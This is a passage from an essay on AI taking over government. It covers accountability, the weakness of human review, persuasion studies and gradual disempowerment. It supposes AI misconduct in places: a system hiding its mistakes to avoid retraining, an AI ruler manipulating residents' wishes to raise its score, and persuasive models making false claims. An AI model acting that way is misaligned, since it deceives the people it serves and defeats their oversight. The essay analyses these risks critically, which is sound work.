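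The hardest problem is who interprets the law for the AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that properly working machines "are embodiments of law", but they embody the law as somebody has programmed it. If the government's own legal office decides how the AI reads the law, the safeguard is weak. The Australian department responsible for Robodebt, for example, insisted for years that the scheme was legal. If each model reaches its own view, a company's training choices decide what the police may do, and the same reading applies in every police station at once. Independent courts are the natural alternative, but they are slow. The South Korean court ruled on the martial law decree four months after the night soldiers had to decide whether to obey it.

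Developers could train AI enforcers to do roughly what those soldiers did. If an order's legality was in serious doubt and delay would do little harm, the system would not act until a court or legislature had ruled. This rule would need exceptions, since a lawful government may urgently need the police to protect a parliament from a mob. A ruler who controlled the model's training could also remove this caution from every copy at once, without needing any officer willing to carry out the order.

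## Accountability and the limits of human oversight

People harmed by a bad official decision usually want it reversed, but they also want whoever made it to explain it, and to lose something if the explanation is poor. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

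The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Someone other than the forum can also impose them. For example, many ombudsmen cannot punish an agency, but parliament can put pressure on the minister in charge of it. Some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens also does not count transparency as accountability, since an agency could publish everything it does without anyone questioning it.

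### Can an AI system be accountable?

Suppose a housing agency has handed its decisions to an AI system, which refuses a ground-floor flat to a tenant with bad knees.

The system can explain the refusal, probably better than a busy official would. It can answer forty follow-up questions at midnight, in Polish or Somali. A court could also have it decide the case again with one fact changed, which is hard to do fairly with an official who remembers the first decision. But the system's explanation may not describe what actually produced the decision, a weakness that people's explanations share. The system also explains itself only because the agency has set it up to do so. If the agency changes that setting, the tenant has only the letter the law requires. In California, counties must send people who apply for food assistance a notice with the legal basis for the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic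 Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that this notice is often the only justification anyone outside the agency can see.

An AI system fails the test most clearly on consequences. It has no salary or career to lose. The agency can retrain it or switch it off, but that is more like repairing a machine than disciplining an official. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence, so a successful appeal by the tenant would qualify in a weak sense. But consequences are also meant to make people careful beforehand, as when an official expects to face a committee. A system that cared about avoiding retraining might be worse than one that didn't, since it would have a reason to hide its mistakes.

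In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A well-trained AI system could have the virtue and be more candid than most officials. But without the mechanism, nobody could make it answer for its decisions if it stopped being candid.

### Four parties to one refusal

Other parties usually help shape a model's decision. Suppose a minister tells housing agencies to cut their waiting lists by a quarter, so one agency sets its system to refuse anyone who scores below 60 for medical need. The supplier has trained the model to give doctors' letters more weight than applicants' own descriptions. A tenant's doctor sends a short letter, and the model scores the tenant 58, so he is refused.

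| | Its part in the refusal | Who can question it | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | The waiting-list target | Parliament, voters | Office |
| Agency | The threshold of 60 | Courts, auditors, the minister | Its budget, its director's job |
| Supplier | How the model weighs evidence | The agency, as a customer | The contract |
| Model | The score of 58 | Anyone the agency allows | Nothing |

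There is an honest defence for all four. The minister has never heard of the tenant. The agency needed some threshold to meet the target, the supplier sold a general tool and did not choose the threshold, and the model applied the one it had. Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

The minister, the agency and the supplier each have something to lose and somebody who can question them, which meets most of Bovens's requirements. But none of them has to explain the refusal as a whole, and no forum can easily question all three. A court might find the threshold lawful without examining how the model weighs letters, which the supplier may treat as a trade secret. A legislature could fix much of this by making one party explain every refusal, including the parts others contributed. The agency is the natural choice because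 it can require the supplier by contract to provide information.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with some machines it would be unfair to pick anyone. His argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. Somebody controls an ordinary machine. If it works as the manual describes, that is the operator, and if it has a flaw, it is the manufacturer.
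3. Nobody has enough control over a machine that learns. The manufacturer did not write the rules that it ends up following, and the operator cannot predict them.
4. A supervisor cannot restore control if the machine knows more than the supervisor does or acts too fast.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Learning machines will therefore cause some harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The argument also applies to a language model that stops learning after its release, because nobody wrote its rules.

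The premise that people cannot give up the machines is weaker for government than for lifts. An agency that cannot predict its software can usually leave the decision with an official, though this takes more time and money. If it chooses the software anyway, it controls that choice. Matthias partly anticipates this objection in a footnote. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but replies that there may have been no safe alternative.

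A broader reply is that institutions can assign liability without asking who understood the decision. Employers commonly have to pay for harm their staff do at work, even if the employer could not have foreseen it. A legislature could similarly make the housing agency pay for every wrongful refusal. If the system makes 50,000 decisions in a year, 1 per cent are wrong and each mistake costs the applicant £800, the agency owes £400,000 for that year. It can budget for that, and it has a reason to buy a better system. Matthias is right that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but insurers don't need such a guarantee.

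Such rules can't help anyone until legislatures pass them. Blaszczyk (2025) notes in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability.

Money also leaves part of the problem unsolved. The tenant would get his £800 but might never learn why the system refused him, and the agency would pay with taxpayers' money. Institutions have an old answer to this too, which is that ministers sometimes resign over mistakes they knew nothing about, because they accepted that risk when they took the job. Matthias might call this unfair, but the risk gives every minister a reason to find out what their department is doing.

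Holding a person responsible for an AI's decisions works as long as that person, or their successor, can change the system. After a full handover, a minister could still resign, but the next minister could not overrule the AI either. Liability rules would then compensate people for bad decisions, but no one would have the power to prevent more of them.

### The moral crumple zone

Institutions can also blame the wrong person. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the people who operate automated systems often protect the technology and its designers by taking the blame.

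In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators had turned off backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing in. No instrument in the control room showed the level of cooling water directly, so they had to infer it from a tank reading, which was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident. Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on "human error", meaning error by the operators and not by the people who had designed the control room.

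A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. But the safety driver at the wheel had been looking down, and within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

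Elish argues that these operators got far more of the blame than their share of the control, though she does not say they did nothing wrong. Operators are not always blamed this way. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the press heard of the accidents only after months of investigation. Operators seem most at risk when an accident is public from the first day and they could, at least in theory, have stopped it.

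An official who approves an AI system's decisions is in that position. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the same chief had admitted the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief was among those who had chosen the software.

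### Rules that require a human reviewer

Governments have nevertheless made human oversight their main safeguard, meaning that a person monitors an AI system's decisions and can stop or change them. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

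He thinks all three approaches are weak. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". Giving officials discretion helps only if they know when to use it. Requiring meaningful human involvement is vague, because none of the seven documents defines what would make involvement meaningful.

Green objects more broadly that these rules make bad systems easier to adopt. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing because they could disregard it. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have got the same one without the score. As Green says, the score has no purpose if it changes no sentences, and if it does change some, the court needed to know whether it changed them for the better.

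### How well people check AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong so often, so the study shows how far people will follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work.

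Errors from language models can also mislead people, even those with training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did. Doctors whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version did not.

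Other studies find smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tissue samples fell above or below a 25 per cent threshold, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these new errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

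The most encouraging evidence comes from studies of people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but it did not test whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

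American judges often override risk scores, and Green cites evidence that they do so mostly to lock up people whose scores favored release. Reviewers have trouble telling good advice from bad, which is harder than trusting or distrusting all of it.

### Seventy-two seconds a case

Most experiments also give people more time than a government office would. Suppose the housing agency gives one reviewer 400 of the system's decisions to approve in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each case, enough to read about 300 words at a normal speed, perhaps the doctor's letter and the system's summary.

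For comparison, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested doctors on short written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 took an average of 519 seconds per case, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. At that pace, the reviewer would finish 55 cases a day, and the agency would need seven more people.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of company emissions. The workers spent about 55 seconds on each figure, roughly the agency's pace, and judged 66 to 68 per cent correctly. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required them to understand a rule. If the system misapplied a rule in eight of the 400 cases and the reviewer did no better than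 these workers, she would catch two or three. She might do better, since housing officials know their rules better than online workers do.

Paying a bonus for accuracy made no difference, and neither did people's first impression of the AI, but extra effort did. Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures. These included fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The extra effort is usually much greater in a government office. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to justify each refusal she reverses, ten reversals take 100 minutes and leave her about 58 seconds for each of the other 390 cases.

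### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Hiring more reviewers will not help the agency if the system makes better decisions than they do. Suppose the system gets 20 of every 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, while a careful reviewer working alone gets 100 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. She will disagree with the system in 116 cases. She will be right in 18 of them, and the system will be right in the other 98. If she overrides it every time she disagrees, errors rise from 20 to 100.

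In general, the change in accuracy is

s × (2r − 1)

where s is the share of decisions that the reviewer overrides and r is the share of those overrides that are right. Overrides help only if more than half are right. Here s is 0.116 and r is about 0.155, so accuracy falls by eight percentage points, from 98 to 90 per cent. But if she overrides only 20 decisions, after telephoning the applicants, and is right about 15 of them, accuracy rises to 99 per cent.

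Medicine may already have reached this stage for some written cases. In a trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which working with AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors and the AI together still did not reliably beat the AI alone. These trials show that doctors added little that the scoring could detect, not that they made the AI worse. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.

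An agency in this position will come under pressure to drop its reviewers. It will see from its own figures that they cost money and cause mistakes, and an applicant who lost a flat because of a wrong override may sue. The reviewer will also feel pressure not to override the system, because a wrong override is her mistake alone, whereas the system shares the mistake when she approves a bad decision. So she stops overriding, and a manager then asks why the agency pays someone who approves 99.9 per cent of decisions.

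Green found that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. That makes sense for a poor system, but with a very good one it gives reviewers an incentive to disagree without reason.

### Checking the goal

These calculations assume that the system has the right goal. Suppose a council uses AI to allocate home-care visits to prevent hospital admissions. The system gives none to a widower who is in good health but has not had a conversation since March. The decision is correct as a forecast of admissions. A reviewer who gives him three hours a week lowers the system's measured accuracy, but her decision may better serve the purpose of home care. The Dutch demands that parents repay their whole childcare allowances would likewise have passed any check of the arithmetic.

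This is the best reason to keep human review after AI has become more accurate than the reviewers, but it calls for a different kind of review. Overriding one decision helps one widower, but the system still doesn't account for the others. The reviewer needs a way to report that the system's goal is wrong, and somebody with the power to change that goal has to read the report.

The official also needs time, but she does not need to see every case. If she spent twelve minutes on each of 40 cases a day, instead of 72 seconds on each of 400, she would see 800 of the 8,000 cases in a month of twenty working days. If one case in a hundred involved someone like the widower, she would see about eight such cases and could probably spot the pattern. No human would check the other 7,200 cases, so the people involved would need an appeal to somebody with enough time to listen. *The Illusion of Opting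 in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that oversight has focused too much on the official reviewing the decision and too little on whether the person affected can understand and question it.

Another AI system could look for such patterns faster, but the council would still have to decide whether loneliness is a reason for home care. Reviewers can also disagree for bad reasons. In one American sentencing study reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026), the offender's race, age and employment all helped to predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. Elected councillors should therefore weigh a reviewer's objection to a goal, and they may reject it.

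### When review works

Review works better if the reviewer has information that the system lacks. *Man and machine* describes a group of judges who outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they considered details in the case file that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or aggravating circumstances. An agency could give the system such details too, which would shrink the reviewer's advantage. That advantage would last longest for things that people learn by visiting a flat or talking to the tenant.

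*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people rely less on an AI's wrong advice if they have to reach their own decision before seeing it. Explanations help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Otherwise they can increase people's trust in wrong answers. It would help if the housing system quoted the line it relied on in the doctor's letter, because the reviewer could check that in ten seconds, whereas a page of fluent reasoning might persuade her without helping her check the answer.

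Warnings can help if they distinguish between cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light for each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Three models from different families set the light's colour, so the doctors were partly relying on other AI systems to check the first one, which would fail where all the models share a mistake.

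Choosing the right reviewers may matter more than paying them well. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct answers. An agency that recruits its reviewers from the team that bought the software is probably choosing people who like AI.

Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to get public approval for it. Agencies could test their oversight at little expense by planting errors, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans to test baggage screeners. The housing agency could add twenty wrong refusals a month to the reviewer's queue, withdraw them before they reach any tenant, and publish how many she caught. If she caught six, parliament could ask the agency's director, who set her quota of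 400 cases a day, to explain why she missed the other fourteen.

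## What people would still do: consume and set goals

After a full handover, people would say what they wanted and enjoy the results, while AI would find the facts, work out what to do, write the rules and enforce them. Nobody would take part in governing, even to the limited extent that a reviewer who checks forty cases a day does.

Several writers have described parts of this arrangement, but few have set it out in full. In *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagined robot companies with robot workers and robot owners. He considered the reply that these companies would still serve humans, as "the end consumers whom everyone is eventually trying to please", but worried that they might trade only with one another. Elon Musk has called a future in which nobody needs to work "the most likely outcome", according to a transcript in *The future of AI*. In the first part of *Rule by AI* (2026),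 the blogger Koenfucius's interview with Claude, the model answers that an AI ruler would have to know every relevant fact, including what people want.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who said that permanent rule by a (hopefully benevolent) AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see any other once superintelligence existed.

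Musk named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as the best portrait of such a future. In the novels, AIs called Minds run the ships and habitats, and people mostly play, travel and fall in love. But the Culture is more democratic than the arrangement described here, because anyone can propose a ballot on any issue and every citizen has one vote, as Banks explained in his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994).

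### Four parts of agency

Human agency in public life has at least four parts: having ends, choosing means, exercising judgement and answering for results. Suppose the residents of a small town want teenagers to have somewhere to go in the evening. They could pursue that end by reopening the old cinema, paying for a youth club or running a late bus to the city. They have to judge whether a youth club's noise would be fair to the pensioners next door. If the club floods in its first winter, the councillors who chose the building will have to answer to voters at the next election.

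After a handover, the residents would still set the goal. AI would choose the club, set its closing time and deal with the pensioners, and nobody in the town would answer for the flood. Only one of the four parts would therefore remain in public life, though all four could continue in private life, where people would still bring up children, run choirs and argue about holidays. A reader's comment on *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* imagines a milder version where a superintelligence enforces a few hard limits, especially on building rival AIs, and leaves people a lot of agency within them. If that agency included governing their own towns, most of what this section describes would not happen.

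Setting goals is hard to separate from deciding how to achieve them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the philosopher John Dewey argued that people cannot judge an end without considering the means. He used Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down a house whenever they want more. Wanting pork is reasonable, but not if getting it means burning down a house each time. Similarly, residents who ask for a late bus may not know that running it will mean closing the library on Saturdays.

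A good AI system would tell the residents the price and ask again. It might offer the cinema as a cheaper option and ask what they thought about the noise. But the residents would then be choosing means and exercising judgement, and if the AI had to accept their answer, this would be delegation again. An AI ruler would therefore have to give back more of the governing the more seriously it took people's goals.

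People would also keep some power as consumers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) counts consumer choice and voting among the explicit ways people control the systems around them. However, consumers can refuse to buy a product but can't opt out of a law, and those who live on wages would have less influence as wages paid for a smaller share of all spending.

### Nozick's machines

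In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A user would float in a tank and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just experience doing them.

The refusal may partly reflect a dislike of change. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, nearly half chose to stay. In a poll that Koenfucius mentions in the interview's second part, a large majority rejected a carefree life as well-cared-for pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. The wording may have influenced that result too, since few people would like to be called a pet. A poll that described the same life as early retirement might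 have gone differently.

AI government would produce real results, such as an actual youth club for the teenagers, so the experience machine is also a poor match for it. Nozick's less famous "result machine" fits better, since it produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced. He found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us".

How disturbing it is for a machine to achieve people's goals for them depends on the goal. Someone who wants malaria to end should be glad if a machine ends it tomorrow, and it would be very wrong to prefer a delay in order to take part. But someone who wants to bring up a daughter does not want a machine to do it for them. Political goals often combine both kinds of desire. A campaigner for clean rivers wants the rivers to be clean, and may also want to help clean them.

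A result machine would satisfy the first wish and make the second impossible to fulfil. People could still write novels or climb mountains for the sake of doing it, but they could no longer change how their society works. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* objects for this reason to a comfortable but static society with a fixed ruling class, and adds that "we should not kill human ambition, if we can help it".

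### Tocqueville's mild despotism

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville worried about what comfort would do to citizens. He described a government that looks after people's pleasures, manages their main concerns and covers society with a network of small, complicated rules. It rarely forces anyone to act but constantly discourages people from acting on their own. He wrote that it would resemble a parent if it were preparing people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them children.

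Tocqueville did not think elections would solve the problem, because citizens would stop being dependent only long enough to choose their master. He also doubted that people who had given up managing their own affairs could choose good leaders. The same doubt applies to a society that votes on goals once a year and leaves everything else to AI. If no one in that society has ever had to budget for a police force, a vote for "safer streets" may reflect little more than how voters feel at the time.

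Having a state that looks after people does not by itself seem to make them passive, although Tocqueville feared in 1840 that it would. Denmark's government provides and regulates a great deal, yet more than 80 per cent of Danes vote in general elections. But Danes also run much of that state themselves, as councillors, officials and parents on school boards, so we can't infer from Denmark what would happen if people stopped doing the governing.

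### A town whose every wish comes true

Suppose AI runs a town so well that it grants every wish. One resident wants a quiet square and another wants a market, so the AI builds two squares. Each resident talks to the AI, and nobody needs to discuss anything with their neighbours. The residents are rich, healthy and free to leave.

Some things would still be missing, because they exist only if people decide on them together. Suppose the residents' grandparents drove out a religious minority, and many residents now want the town to apologise. The AI could write a moving letter, pay compensation and put up a monument, but the town would not have apologised unless the residents had agreed to do so. The same is true of making peace with an enemy or adopting a constitution.

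The residents would also know very little about one another. If the AI began to grant some people's wishes less fully than others', each person would see only their own case, and they would have no habit of meeting to compare. If they wished for a council with real power, an AI that granted every wish would have to set one up, so the arrangement would end if enough people wanted it to.

### Mill, Danaher and the case for private life

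John Stuart Mill thought people would lose something even if they never missed it. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that mental and moral powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used". He imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, fight battles and try cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them.

Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill discussed a good despot, a man of "superhuman mental activity" who manages all the affairs of a passive people. He allowed that such a ruler might govern well, but objected that few people would take the trouble to think about public questions if their thoughts could have no effect.

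Juries, where ordinary people decide something important, provide some evidence for Mill's view that taking part leads to more taking part. John Gastil and colleagues matched American jury records with voting records and found that people who had seldom voted were more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal trial, although voting more often is not the same as judging better.

The philosopher John Danaher (2019) updates Mill's worry in "The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency". A moral agent can act responsibly and answer for what they do, while a moral patient is someone whom others can benefit or wrong, such as a newborn baby. Adults are normally both, but Danaher fears that if machines solve people's problems for them, people will act less and less as agents and become mainly recipients of benefits.

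But a person can be a full moral agent without governing anybody. Someone who nurses a dying friend makes hard choices and has to live with them. Handing over government would take away one large area of responsibility, and Danaher's fear would come true only if AI took over most of the others as well. In *Automation and Utopia*, published the same year, Danaher himself defends a life of games and other freely chosen pursuits after machines have taken over work.

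Supporters of handover can add that most people already leave government to others. In 1819 the politician Benjamin Constant contrasted the ancient Greeks, who spent their days in the assembly, with modern people, who mainly want to enjoy their private lives in peace. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found that many Americans dislike political argument and would rather not take part in it. About a third agreed that government might run better if unelected experts made the decisions. One voter among 30 million would also lose very little influence in a handover, and might get shorter hospital queues.

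This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to sit on committees, but a weaker one for handover. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also found that people wanted to be able to step in when something went badly wrong. Constant himself ended his lecture by warning that people absorbed in private life might give up their share of political power too easily. Each of the 30 million voters loses almost nothing alone, but together they lose the ability to dismiss the government. Even someone who has not attended a council meeting in twenty years benefits because councillors know she could.

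### Whether ambitions would stay people's own

If people kept only the role of setting goals, it would matter a great deal who influenced those goals. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI can shift political opinions. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

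The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average method moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Giving people a lot of information worked best, but some of it was false. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

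People seem to change their minds more slowly when the persuader is human, but they are no safer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

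When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers, and many people would not spend fifteen minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot. Agreeing with a policy is also a much smaller matter than having an ambition in life.

But a society that told AI what it wanted would have such conversations all the time. How far their effects add up is an open question, and it matters more here than the effect of any single conversation. The company behind the system could also decide which positions the system would argue for, a power that Hackenburg and colleagues warn about.

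A goal can come from an outside influence and still be a person's own. A girl may want to be a doctor because of a television series and still be a doctor at sixty. A reasonable test is whether she would keep the ambition after learning where it came from. An AI ruler could pass this test by telling people how it had influenced them, but people who had heard only one side for years might approve of the result anyway.

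A ruler that both shapes and grants people's wishes has a reason to shape them badly. Suppose an AI runs a town of 10,000 people and is scored on the share of residents who have what they want. Of these, 6,000 want a river clean enough to swim in, which would cost £40 million. The AI could clean the river, or it could spend a few pence talking to each of them about the benefits of the existing indoor pool. If this changed what they wanted, the score would rise just as much. Nobody would have to design the AI to do this, because training it to raise the score could be enough.

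### What happens in ordinary conversations

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told AI to change people's minds. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what happens when nobody gives that instruction. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025, looking for ones that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

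In one of their examples, a resident who values a local forest has no time to write to the planners who may clear it, so she asks an AI to draft her comment. If she sends a draft that does not reflect her view, she has acted against her own values even though she understood the facts.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked for whole scripts of romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't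 me".

These figures mostly measure risk rather than actual harm. The researchers found signs of actual distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,100 and of actions against the user's values in about one in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, since users who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and a Claude model rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale.

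Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to the average one. This matters for the town with the river, because people's approval at the time is an obvious way to score an AI ruler. Scoring it that way would reward the system for telling people what they liked to hear, and perhaps for making their decisions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer, and do not treat deference as harmful in itself. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, can be acting entirely on her own values.

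### Whether skills fade

Mill's claim about unused powers is easier to test in medicine than in politics, because doctors' results can be counted. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that points out possible growths in the bowel, but only on some days. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

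The study was not a controlled experiment. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect what the doctors found.

A later trial in Norway did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

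| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was better or worse after AI than before it. In a small Polish study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality later.

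The two larger studies may not conflict. The first Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so it could detect a decline in finding tiny ones that the Norwegian trial would miss. The Polish doctors also kept using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had lost it altogether. Doctors who know they will soon have AI again may look a little less carefully without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which is easier to correct than a lost skill. It would also fit the Polish researchers' suggestion, quoted by Scientific American, that doctors become "less motivated, less focused".

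Officials are the closest parallel to these doctors. A benefits officer who has judged cases for twenty years could lose some of her skill at spotting unusual ones, as the Polish doctors may have lost some of theirs. But all these doctors kept doing examinations themselves, with or without AI. After a handover, the officer would judge no cases, and her successor would never have judged one. The colonoscopy studies did not test so large a change, so the Norwegian result is only mildly reassuring about officials.

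We can learn even less about citizens from the studies. Most people have never drafted a budget, so they have no such skill to lose. Many can chair a meeting, argue with a neighbour without falling out, or tell when a politician is bluffing, but nobody measures these abilities the way hospitals count the adenomas doctors find. Some losses would not matter much. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who sets goals for an AI government would need to check its account of how things are going.

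People might not notice that they were losing that ability while the AI governed well. A reader commenting on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that the AI's success would make the problem worse, because no failure would expose what people had forgotten, and paying them to stay in practice would look like a waste of money.

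## How people could lose control without deciding to give it up

A society could end up under AI government without anyone proposing a handover. A hospital replaces its rota planners with software that does the job better, a bank replaces its loan officers, and a ministry replaces its analysts. Each decision may be sensible on its own. Kulveit and colleagues call the possible result gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over society as AI takes their places, even though no AI system seizes power.

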